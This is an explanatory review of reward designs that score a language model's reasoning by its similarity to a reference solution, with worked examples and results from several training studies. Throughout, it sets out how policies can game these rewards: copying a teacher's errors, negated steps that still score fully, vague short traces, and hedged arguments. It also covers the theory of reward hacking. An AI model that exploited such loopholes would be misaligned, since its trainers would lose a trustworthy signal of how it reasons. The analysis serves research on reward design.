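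Correcting a teacher's mistake therefore lowers the reward. Suppose the teacher had written 3×4=13, 2×5=10, 12+10=22, where the first equation is wrong but the final total is correct. Li and colleagues' formula gives one point for a correct answer plus half the F1 score, so a trace that copies the mistake gets 1.50 and a trace that corrects it gets 1.33. In general, correcting one step of a reference with m steps lowers the reward by 0.5/m.

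Some published references contain mistakes. Gulluk and Gevaert print one for a chest scan that shows a herniation (a bulge out of the normal position) of the right upper lobe. It describes apparent displacement in the lower part of the right lung, then gives the upper-lobe option as the answer without explaining the change. If a policy described a displaced upper lobe instead, its rationale would support the answer better but match the reference less closely.

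A reference can also end in the wrong answer. Li and colleagues took their references from DeepSeek-V3.2, which correctly answers 59.1 per cent of their test questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The training questions are different ones from the same set, so unless developers remove the failures, a good share of the references will argue for a wrong answer. The program checks the student's answer against the answer key but compares the student's reasoning with the teacher's. When the teacher is wrong, a trace earns the highest possible reward, 1.50, by copying the teacher's wrong reasoning and then stating the correct answer.

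Conversely, valid reasoning can score low if it doesn't match a stored reference. The different route to £22 has an F1 score of 0 on equations. Adding that route as a second reference would fix this, but most problems have more valid solutions than anyone will write down.

### A false step and a true paraphrase

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with the chemistry question mentioned earlier, which asks how many carbon atoms a molecule has after three reactions. The starting molecule has nine, and the teacher's first and third steps each add one, for an answer of 11.

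The student's false last step "removes a methylene unit" (a carbon atom with two hydrogens). By that reasoning the answer should be 9, but the student answers 11. Two of the three anchors match, so the F1 score is 4/6 = 0.67 and the total reward is 1.33.

The table shows what the same student would have earned with other versions of the last step, if the final answer stayed at 11.

| Last step | True? | F1 | Total reward |
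|---|---|---|---|
| "adds one carbon unit" | Yes | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| "does not add one carbon unit" | No | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| (no last step) | – | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| "adds a methylene unit" | Yes | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| "removes a methylene unit" | No | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The student's trace gets a lower score, but a true statement in other words would have lowered it by exactly the same amount. Li and colleagues present the lower score as a finer signal than accuracy alone, since both the teacher and the student reach the right answer. The student would even have scored higher by skipping the step than by stating it correctly with the word "methylene", because an anchor that does not match reduces both precision and recall, while a missing anchor reduces only recall. The negated sentence gets the full score because the extraction rule drops the word "not".

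### Whether a wrong answer can outrank a right one

Most developers combine similarity with an answer reward, partly to keep wrong answers below right ones. However, a wrong rollout can still outrank a right one if similarity can add more points than the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

The formula of Li and colleagues gives a right answer at least 1.00 and a wrong answer at most 0.50, so right answers always score higher unless they are in the wrong format, which gets 0. Gulluk and Gevaert, like Tao and colleagues, give similarity a maximum of 1, the same as for a right answer. Their exponential is always above 0, so a right answer earns more than 1 from the two terms together, and a wrong one earns at most 1.

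Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a reward that does allow a reversal. A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. Each of their multiple-choice medical questions comes with a path of such facts leading to the answer. A right answer gets 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The program then adds

path term = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3, 1.5)

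Coverage is the share of words in the path's entity names that also occur in the trace. The 0.3 applies only if at least two of those words occur there, and a separate factor reduces the term for repetitive text.

A trace that names everything on the path but chooses the wrong option gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while one that chooses the right option without naming anything on the path gets 0.1. The score doesn't depend on how the trace relates the named items to each other, so the wrong trace can get 0.5 even if it says nothing true about them.

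The reversal requires a fairly extreme pair of traces. Once the right trace contains two of the path's words, it also gets the 0.3, and a wrong trace can score higher only if the right trace's coverage is below one twelfth. A trace that discusses the patient will usually repeat a few of the path's words that appear in the question. The reversal is most likely for right answers whose reasoning is very short or uses other names for the same diseases and drugs.

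When a reversal occurs, though, its size doesn't affect the advantages. Kansal and Jha sample only two rollouts per question, and GRPO always turns two unequal rewards into advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, because it divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap. The wrong trace with a reward of 0.5 would get 0.71, and the right trace with 0.1 would get −0.71.

The penalty of −1 is less severe than it looks because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so rewards of 0.1 and −1 have the same effect as 1.1 and 0. Using them instead of an ordinary answer reward of 1 or 0 changes the order of two rollouts only when their path terms differ by between 1 and 1.1.

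| Reward | Right answer minus wrong answer | Most that similarity can add | Can a wrong answer outrank a right one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer + 0.5 × F1 on anchors | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Answer + exponential of DTW distance | 1 | 1 | No |
| Answer + knowledge-graph path term | 1.1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2M/T on each step, no answer term | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The first three rows assume that both rollouts have the required format. The last row is the reward of Deng and colleagues.

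### Why a small weight may not soften the pressure

A developer who worries about these effects might give similarity a small weight. In GRPO, this helps only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

Suppose every rollout in a group has the same answer score a, because all are right or all are wrong, and all have the right format. With similarity s_i and weight λ, rollout i gets

r_i = a + λs_i

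The group's mean reward is a + λs̄, where s̄ is the mean similarity, and the standard deviation of the rewards is λ times the standard deviation of the similarities. The advantage is therefore

A_i = λ(s_i − s̄) / (λ × SD(s)) = (s_i − s̄) / SD(s)

The weight cancels. A weight of 0.05 has the same effect in this group as a weight of 0.5, and only a weight of exactly 0 removes the pressure. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a minute weight would fade eventually.)

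The table compares two groups of rollouts. The first has four rollouts for the chemistry question, all with the right answer. One ends with the teacher's phrase, one leaves out the last step, one has the true paraphrase and one has the false step. The second is a mixed group for the pens problem, in which the only right answer comes from the different route.

| Group | Similarities | Advantages with weight 0.5 | Advantages with weight 0.05 |
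|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1, 0.80, 0.67, 0.67 | 1.38, 0.11, −0.74, −0.74 | 1.38, 0.11, −0.74, −0.74 |
| One right, three wrong | 0 (right); 0.67, 0.33, 0 (wrong) | 1.43; −0.10, −0.48, −0.86 | 1.50; −0.47, −0.50, −0.53 |

In the mixed group with the smaller weight, the right answer gets by far the largest advantage, as a developer would expect, and the three wrong ones get nearly equal advantages however much they resemble the reference. In the group with only right answers, the update makes the true paraphrase less likely, by the same amount as it does the false step. An outcome reward alone would have no effect on this group.

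Uniform groups are common. Koyluoglu's small model was always right or always wrong on about half of its problems. Li and colleagues sample four rollouts per question. Before any training, one of their student models, Qwen3-4B, solves 88.1 per cent of the test problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Four independent attempts with that success rate would all be right or all be wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the true figure is higher because problems vary in difficulty. If the training problems are about as hard as the test problems, similarity alone determines the update in most groups from the start.

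The share of groups with only right answers also grows as the policy improves. Training with an outcome reward stops changing how the policy solves problems it has mastered, while training with a similarity reward keeps moving those solutions towards the teacher's at full strength.

Developers most want a signal in groups where every answer is wrong. But if the reference is also wrong, the rollout that best reproduces the teacher's mistake may rank highest in these groups, whatever the weight.

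Some variants of GRPO avoid the cancellation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage in a uniform group is λ(s_i − s̄). The chemistry group would then have advantages of about 0.11, 0.01, −0.06 and −0.06 with a weight of 0.5, and a tenth of those values with a weight of 0.05. Li and colleagues used Dr. GRPO in some experiments, but they list scaling within the group among their reinforcement learning settings without noting an exception for Dr. GRPO, so those runs may have kept the division.

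### Incentives to write more or less

**DTW can reward a very short trace.** Suppose a reference has three steps, leaving aside the final answer. One policy writes a single line at a distance of 0.7 from each step. All three steps must pair with that line, so the total distance is 2.1. Another policy writes six steps, two for each reference step, each at a distance of 0.4 from its partner. Its total distance is 2.4.

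Gulluk and Gevaert divide by the number of reference steps, which gives 0.70 for the single line and 0.80 for the six steps. The corresponding rewards are 0.50 and 0.45. The six-step trace gets the lower reward, even though each of its steps is closer to the reference, because it has more distances to add up.

More generally, let the single line be at a distance D from every reference step, and let each step of a longer trace be at a distance d from its partner. With n steps in the longer trace and m in the reference, the single line wins if

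D < (n/m) × d

A trace with twice as many steps as the reference scores higher than the single line only if each step is less than half as far from its partner as the line is. A vague line that could fit any question would be further away than 0.7, perhaps at 1.0. At 1.0, it would outscore traces whose steps are at d = 0.4 only if they were more than two and a half times as long as the reference. A line that restates the question's subject matter has a better chance of outscoring a trace.

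Dividing by the reference's length does not help, because all the rollouts in a group share the same reference, so their order stays the same. Dividing by the number of pairs on the path would reverse the order, giving the single line 0.70 and the six steps 0.40. But a policy could then reduce the effect of a bad step by repeating a good one.

Tao and colleagues ran into this problem in training. DTW led their model to write almost no reasoning, which was one reason they used subsequence DTW.

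**Subsequence DTW never penalizes text at either end.** In the same example, without jumps, the single line still has a total distance of 2.1. The six-step trace can start its match at the second step and end it at the fifth, so its distance includes only four pairs instead of six. Its distance is then 1.6, so the longer trace now scores better than the single line.

A drawback of the free ends is that only the best attempt counts when a trace contains several in a row. For a video of a surfer, a policy could argue first that the surfer will stand up and then that the surfer will fall, and the score would reflect whichever argument was closer to the reference. The answer reward still requires the policy to commit to one answer, but the similarity term doesn't require its reasoning to settle on one outcome.

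**F1 rewards guesses above a certain probability.** Suppose a policy considers adding one more anchor, which has a probability p of extending the common subsequence by one. The expected score rises from 2L/(n + m) to 2(L + p)/(n + m + 1) if

p > L/(n + m) = F1/2

When the current score is 0.67, adding another equation is worthwhile if it has more than a one in three chance of appearing in the reference at that point. When the score is 0.2, a one in ten chance is enough. Whether the equation is true or relevant matters only through its effect on that probability.

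By the same rule, adding a check that the reference does not contain never raises the score. If a perfect copy of the pens solution also verifies its total with 22−10=12, its score falls from 1.00 to 6/7 = 0.86. Prose without anchors does not affect the score, so a policy can still write any amount of it without penalty.

### Potential-based shaping

In reinforcement learning, shaping means giving a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, cites a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

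Klassen's simplified version shows why. The agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. Moving forward and then back therefore gains it (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point. The agent can repeat this forever and collect more than it would by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and gives an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ of

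F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. On the bicycle, moving forward raises the potential by 3 and moving back lowers it by 3. A move forward and back now earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, exactly what it earned without shaping.

Adding this kind of reward does not change which policies are optimal. The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. Along any sequence of states, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The theorem requires the final potential to be 0 in this case, so the sum depends only on the starting state.

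Li and colleagues call their similarity term a "dense shaping signal", but the same guarantee does not apply to it. In text generation, the state is the question plus everything written so far. If the potential is the F1 score of the unfinished trace, a policy that copies the three pens equations would get 0.5 for the first, 0.3 for the second and 0.2 for the third. To satisfy the theorem, the program would then have to deduct 1.0 when the trace ends. The different route would get 0 throughout with no deduction, so both traces would finish with a shaping total of 0. A similarity reward leaves out the final deduction, so the copy finishes 1.0 ahead of the different route.

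These projects use GRPO with one total reward per rollout, so adding the deduction would make every shaping total 0 and similarity would have no effect. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns rewards to separate steps, where it may speed up learning. It would also preserve the faults of the original reward. If that reward depends only on the answer, a right answer after invalid reasoning remains optimal.

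*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse: any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Li and colleagues do know more, because their similarity term is too small to raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's, so the best rollout still has the right answer. An outcome reward treats all rollouts with the right answer as equally good, but with the similarity term added, only those whose anchors also match the teacher's are optimal.

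### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives the first a higher average score and the true reward gives the second a higher one. If no such pair exists, raising the average proxy score can never lower the average true reward.

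In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot gets a point for the attic only, it scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, a plan with a higher score is never worse for the owner, so this proxy is unhackable.

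That holds only while the robot follows fixed plans. Suppose it cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. On average, it scores 1.2 and cleans 1.2 rooms. If it instead always cleans the attic and kitchen, it scores 1 and cleans two rooms, so the proxy ranks the unreliable behavior higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies includes all random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Their main step is to mix the best and worst policies in different proportions. For any other policy, one mixture equals it on the true reward and one equals it on the proxy. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them does better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other. The result still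 holds if the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

Language models choose tokens at random, so the theorem is relevant to them. It also shows a limit to the earlier finding that a wrong answer can't outrank a right one under the formula of Li and colleagues. Suppose one policy always solves the pens problem correctly by the different route, for an average reward of 1.00. A second policy copies the reference four times out of five, for a reward of 1.50 each time, and otherwise writes the wrong copy that ends in 23, for 0.33 each time. The second policy's average reward is 1.27, and it would still be above 1.00 if that policy were right only 58 per cent of the time.

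Training would not necessarily turn the first policy into the second. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and the right answer would still rank first in every mixed group. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They cite other researchers' experiments with deliberately imperfect rewards, in which optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

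In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of some starting policy. They call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

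If a pure similarity reward gives its top score only to the reference, the policy that maximizes it on the training questions reproduces the references. Its reasoning is then valid on exactly the questions where the reference is valid. If 90 per cent of the references are valid, the proxy passes this test when the starting model reasons validly on 40 per cent of the questions, because maximizing the reward raises that share to 90 per cent. It fails when the starting model already reasons validly on 95 per cent, because maximizing the reward lowers the share.

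Some formulas also give the top score to invalid texts, such as the chemistry trace with the word "not", so a policy could reach the maximum with worse reasoning than the references contain. A policy that reproduces every training reference might have memorized them, in which case its score would be no evidence of how it reasons on questions without a reference.

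## Training experiments in mathematics, science and software

Adding a similarity reward to the training of a small language model usually raises the share of correct final answers by one to three percentage points. Four teams ran the main experiments on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each team designed its own reward. They all judged their models by final answers or, in software, by whether a repaired program worked, and none reported how often the reasoning steps were true.

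### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

Deng and colleagues call their step-by-step method Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL). They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DeepSeek-R1's 1,000 solutions as references, excluding 60 kept for validation and any that did not split into numbered steps.

The policy thinks privately, then adds one step to a partial solution by R1. Its reward is the matching-blocks ratio between that step and R1's, and the private thinking does not count towards it. Deng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite solutions into steps with short titles such as "Isolate x", so the policy learned to match some of Gemini's wording.

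They also found that results improved further when they gave the policy the title of the step it had to write. The policy then only has to work out how to do the step, not which step to do next. In the tests, it gets neither titles nor R1's earlier steps and must write the whole solution.

The reward has no term for the final answer, and the last step of a solution, where the answer usually appears, is never a target. Any improvement in final answers must therefore come from practice on the intermediate steps.

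The tests were three competitions (AMC23, with 40 problems, and AIME24 and AIME25, with 30 each) and a set called Minerva Math. Deng and colleagues scored each competition twice, once on a single attempt in which the model always picks the most probable token, and once as an average over 32 random attempts. They scored Minerva Math once, which makes seven scores in total. The table gives their published average of all seven and the average of the three 32-attempt scores, which depend less on luck.

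| Training | Seven scores, as published | Three 32-attempt scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| SRL | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 | 24.7 |

The largest difference in the table is between SRL and fine-tuning. Both use R1's solutions, but fine-tuning lowered the model's score by about eight points, while SRL did not lower it. Outcome training after fine-tuning recovered only about one point. This supports Deng and colleagues' argument that small models do badly when they have to reproduce long, difficult solutions token by token.

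The advantage over the outcome reward is much less certain. SRL's seven scores exceed the untrained model's by 16 points in total, but 10 of those points come from solving three more AIME problems on single attempts, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. In the 32-attempt scores, SRL is 0.4 points ahead of the outcome reward, and the combination of the two is 1.2 points ahead. Deng and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across training runs, so chance could explain gaps of this size.

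The published average for SRL also appears to be wrong. The seven scores in its row average 26.9, not 27.6, while the printed averages in the other rows match their scores. With the corrected figure, SRL gains 2.3 points over the untrained model instead of 3.0, and its lead over whole-solution similarity falls from 1.7 points to 1.0.

Much of SRL's gain depends on a filter that discards a question if its eight rollouts get nearly equal rewards, and samples others until the batch is full. Without this filter the average was 24.7, about the same as with no training. A plausible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which turns differences of a thousandth in similarity into full-sized advantages. The filter removes the groups where this would happen.

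Deng and colleagues report that their models plan ahead, add more thinking partway through a solution and check their answers. Their examples come from models that were trained on outcomes after SRL, so they don't show which reward produced the behaviour. The trained model's solutions were about as long as the untrained model's, so extra length doesn't explain the gain in accuracy.

### Software repairs

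Deng and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICLR 2026 conference, also applied SRL to software. The references were 5,000 sessions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a verified fix for a programming problem. A step is a command that the agent sends to the computer, such as one that opens a file, and the sessions yielded 134,000 training items. The policy is given the session so far, generates reasoning, and issues a command. The reward is the similarity between its command and Claude's.

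Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was trained with SRL and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. When given the files that needed changing, the model fixed 5.8 per cent of the problems (29) before SRL and 14.8 per cent (74) after. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 3.2 per cent before and 8.6 per cent after. These gains are too large to be explained by luck on a few problems.

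However, these results do not establish that SRL works better than fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues compare it with SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same base model that scored 8.4 and 4.2 per cent, and call the comparison direct and fair. But SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so SWE-Gym-7B cannot have been trained on the Claude sessions used for SRL. Part of the difference in scores may come from better references. The team did not report results for a model fine-tuned on Claude's sessions, or for one trained with an outcome reward, which they consider impractical for software because checking each fix is slow.

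### SPEAR

SPEAR, the method of Li and colleagues, gives one point for a correct answer plus half of the F1 score on anchors. The student models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, and DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the references. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and went through the questions once.

The table shows accuracy on four test sets for training with GRPO. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

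| Student and training | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 67.10 | 26.80 | 25.75 | 75.67 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 73.54 | 30.40 | 33.83 | 74.75 |
| Outcome reward | 78.54 | 28.20 | 29.29 | 75.74 |
| Outcome and similarity | 81.05 | 30.60 | 31.82 | 76.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 88.10 | 67.40 | 35.35 | 83.95 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 90.98 | 70.20 | 41.41 | 80.90 |
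| Outcome reward | 92.11 | 71.40 | 37.37 | 86.98 |
| Outcome and similarity | 93.93 | 73.80 | 40.91 | 88.36 |

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The average gain from the similarity term was between 1.94 and 2.29 points for every combination of student and algorithm, and all 24 individual comparisons showed a gain. Any one of these gains could be due to chance. For example, Llama's gain on GPQA under GRPO amounts to five more correct answers on 198 test questions. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, although the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same test questions.

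The paper describes the scores as averages of three runs but gives no spread. Each of the students' 22 MATH scores equals a whole number of problems out of 500, which would happen only about a third of the time for an average of three runs. These scores may therefore come from single runs.

The outcome reward did not use the teacher's reasoning, so any sensible way of using that reasoning could have produced the combined reward's gain over it. Fine-tuning on the same text nearly matched the combined reward on MATH with Llama and slightly beat it on GPQA with both students. Fine-tuning did worse on school arithmetic, and it made both students worse at commonsense questions.

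### SPEAR's ablations

Li and colleagues ran an ablation on Llama-3-8B trained with GRPO, removing or replacing one part of the method to see how much it contributed.

| Reward | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.80 | 25.75 |
| Full reward (similarity weight 0.5) | 30.60 | 31.82 |
| No similarity term | 28.40 | 29.80 |
| Similarity weight 0.25 | 29.40 | 30.30 |
| Similarity weight 0.75 | 29.00 | 32.32 |
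| Similarity weight 1.0 | 28.40 | 30.81 |
| Raw tokens in place of anchors | 28.40 | 29.29 |
| Anchors compared without order (Jaccard) | 28.20 | 29.80 |
| Generic anchors such as "however" and "wait" | 28.60 | 28.28 |
| No format condition | 30.00 | 30.30 |
| Similarity and format, no answer reward | 25.40 | 26.77 |

Comparing raw tokens gave exactly the same MATH score as leaving similarity out, 142 problems out of 500, while comparing anchors gave 153. The result fits the idea that a match in wording teaches little and that a match in equations teaches something. The evidence is thin, though. A score near 30 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 problems and 3.3 points on 198 questions. (Differences between two models on the same questions are usually somewhat less noisy than that.)

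Without the answer reward, the student solved 127 MATH problems, 26 fewer than with the full reward and seven fewer than before training. A difference of seven is too small to show that the training did harm. But training the student to match the equations of a teacher that solves 90.2 per cent of these problems did not make it better at solving them. On GPQA, the same training added two correct answers, which hardly counts as an improvement because the untrained Llama scored about what random choice among four options would give.

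The MATH score peaks at a similarity weight of 0.5 and the GPQA score at 0.75. At a weight of 1.0, the MATH score falls back to its level without similarity. The weight cancels out in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, so any real effect must come from mixed groups, where a heavier weight reduces a right answer's lead over wrong ones. But the highest and lowest scores differ by only 11 problems on MATH and five questions on GPQA.

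The similarity term can also lower accuracy when the extraction rule doesn't suit the subject. In a further experiment on Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues swapped the rules, so that the program looked for verbs and their objects in mathematics and for formulas in science. Accuracy was then lower than with the outcome reward alone in five of six cases. With GRPO on GPQA, for example, accuracy was 37.37 with the outcome reward alone, 36.36 with the swapped rule and 40.91 with the right rule. A developer who moves to a new subject would have to design and test new anchors.

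SPEAR's rule for commonsense questions transferred to open-ended requests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's responses with another model's. Adding the similarity term raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on this benchmark by 1.1 to 1.7 points. These requests have no single correct answer, so the gain is in how good the responses look to the judge.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the similarity term with each of two process reward models. Averaged over the three algorithms, the reward model specialized in mathematics scored 0.32 points higher than SPEAR on MATH but 3.37 points lower on GPQA. The one trained on many subjects scored 0.26 points lower than SPEAR on MATH and 0.51 points lower on GPQA. SPEAR therefore does about as well as a learned reward model, and it uses much less compute. The comparison covers only final answers, so it does not show that the two kinds of reward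 produce equally sound reasoning.

The paper shows Llama's answers to one problem before and after training. The problem is to divide 165 in base 7 by 11 in base 2, divide 121 in base 6 by 21 in base 3, and add the results. Before training, Llama converted 11 in base 2 to 2 and answered 55. After training, it wrote 2 + 1 = 3 and got the correct answer, 39. But the new trace also repeats the teacher's equations almost line for line, so the example is as consistent with successful imitation as with better reasoning.

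### Comparing rollouts with each other

Li and colleagues say that the success of an earlier longest-common-subsequence reward motivated their own. The earlier reward, from Dong and Fan's *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025), compares rollouts for the same question with one another and does not use a reference.

They first fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 500 problems, so that it opened each sentence of its reasoning with one of 23 tags, such as "decompose", "verify" or "case analysis". During reinforcement learning, a program finds the longest common subsequence of tags between two rollouts. Let q be the share of a rollout's text that lies in matching steps, after an adjustment for length. The rollout's score against another one is

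- q if both answers are right,
- 1 − q if its own answer is right and the other is wrong,
- −q if both answers are wrong,
- q − 1 if its own answer is wrong and the other is right.

The reward is the average over all the other rollouts. It is at least 0 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Within those limits, any rollout scores higher the more its sequence of moves resembles those of right rollouts and the less it resembles those of wrong ones.

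The length adjustment is meant to stop the policy from padding its steps. A step counts at a quarter of its length if it is twice as long as its partner, at half if the two are equal, and at three quarters if it is half as long. Among rollouts with right answers, a rollout therefore scores higher if its steps are shorter than those of the other rollouts.

After 250 training updates, correct solutions to MATH problems averaged 1,504 tokens, down from 1,873, although the average number of steps rose from 9.6 to 11.6. Average accuracy on three larger test sets fell from 56.7 to 56.0 per cent. With a plain accuracy reward, accuracy fell to 55.2 per cent and solution length hardly changed. These accuracy figures have an uncertainty of about two points, so the only clear result is that the solutions became shorter.

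Because the comparison relies on tags, it also matches two sentences that open with "verify" whether or not either verifies anything. Dong and Fan had more success with a different reward, which uses the model's internal attention between steps to favour reasoning that doesn't depend on just a few steps. It brought accuracy to 58.1 per cent after 150 updates and 57.1 per cent after 250.

### Gradient-aligned rewards

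Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, tried to compare reasoning without relying on wording. They compared how training on each of two texts would change the model. They hypothesized that two correct solutions with similar reasoning should change the model in similar directions, even when their wording differs.

For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, from which its last layer predicts the next token. Zheng and colleagues calculate the gradient of the prediction error with respect to this list, which indicates how each number would have to change to make the actual next token more or less likely. They multiply each entry of the gradient G_t by the corresponding entry of the hidden state h_t, average the results over the tokens of the text, and scale the average to length one:

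v = mean of (G_t ⊙ h_t), divided by its length

The similarity b of a rollout and the reference is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Tokens that the model predicts with confidence have gradients near zero, so the less predictable parts of a solution mostly determine b. Averaging discards the order of the steps, apart from the effect of earlier text on later hidden states.

A rollout with a wrong answer gets no similarity reward at all. One with a right answer gets

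reward = 1 + 0.5 × max(0, b − mean b of the right answers in its group)

and a penalty of 0.6 applies to any rollout in the wrong format. The calculation uses only the last layer of the model and lengthens training by 8.3 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10,000 problems that came with written solutions. They trained every configuration ten times, which makes this the most statistically careful of these experiments. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single sampled attempt.

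| Test | 4B, GRPO | 4B, with gradient similarity | 8B, GRPO | 8B, with gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 7.96 | 8.76 | 6.99 | 8.14 |
| HMMT 2026 | 2.42 | 3.18 | 4.24 | 5.15 |
| HMMT 2025 | 3.83 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.83 | 8.50 | 8.00 | 9.17 |

All of the improvements are statistically significant. The largest relative improvement is 52 per cent, with an algorithm other than GRPO, but the absolute gains are small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so the 4B model's rise from 3.83 to 5.00 per cent under GRPO means it solved 1.5 problems per attempt on average, up from 1.15. The 4B model also improved outside mathematics, by 2.6 points on GPQA and 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, without training on the subject matter of either.

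To find out what the score measures, Zheng and colleagues sorted correct rollouts for six problems by solution method. Rollouts that used the reference's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those that used another correct method. In a geometry problem about an equilateral triangle, the reference solution uses complex-number rotation, and solutions that used distances instead scored 0.11.

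The team concludes from this that the signal captures reasoning rather than surface features. The signal does separate the methods, but solutions that use the same method also tend to share formulas and vocabulary. A better test would compare a solution that uses the reference's method in unfamiliar wording with one that uses a different method in wording close to the reference. The experiment also includes no solutions that reach the right answer through a false step, so it does not test whether the score falls when the reasoning is invalid.

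Valid alternatives to the reference rationale score low on similarity. Zheng and colleagues prove that their reward never gives a correct rollout less than an outcome reward would, and call it safe for that reason. In GRPO, however, a rollout's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, two with a similarity of 0.45 and two with 0.13. The rewards are 1.08 for the first two and 1 for the others, so the advantages are about 0.87 and −0.87. The update makes the two less similar solutions less likely, whereas an outcome reward would not.

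Over 400 updates, the average similarity of correct rollouts to the references rose from 0.10 to 0.42 and its spread narrowed, so the policy moved towards the references' methods. This did not reduce its range of successful solutions relative to ordinary GRPO. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose on every test.

None of the competing methods used the written solutions, so the gains may come from the solutions themselves rather than from the use of gradients. Adding a text-based similarity reward with the same references to the comparison would have separated these two explanations.

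### Similarity as the only reward

Three of the teams also tried rewarding similarity without rewarding the answer, and their results conflict. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy rose, even when the policy wrote whole solutions. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH ended slightly below the untrained model's. Zheng and colleagues tested the 8B model on AIME 2026 and found that accuracy fell well below the baseline.

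The step-by-step format may explain part of the difference. With R1's correct steps already in the prompt, the policy often has to carry out the next calculation to match the next step. If the prompt for the pens problem already contains 3×4=12 and 2×5=10, a policy that writes 12+10=22 gets the full reward and one that writes 12+10=23 gets 0.80. Because every item starts from correct steps, the policy's early mistakes also don't carry over into later steps. But this would not explain why whole-solution similarity also did a little better than no training.

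Another difference is when training stopped. Deng and colleagues trained for up to 30 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on their validation problems, while Li and colleagues made a single pass. If similarity training helps at first and harms later, keeping the best version would select one from the helpful stage. The teams also used different models, problems and units of comparison, and no one has varied these one at a time.

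### Final answers as evidence of reasoning

A correct answer is stronger evidence of sound reasoning on some tests than on others. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model rarely gets one by guessing, while a random guess on GPQA, which offers four options, has a one-in-four chance of being right. In software, the goal is a working fix, so the reasoning behind it matters less. Even on hard mathematics, a correct answer can follow invalid reasoning, as about half of the correct olympiad answers did in the benchmark mentioned earlier.

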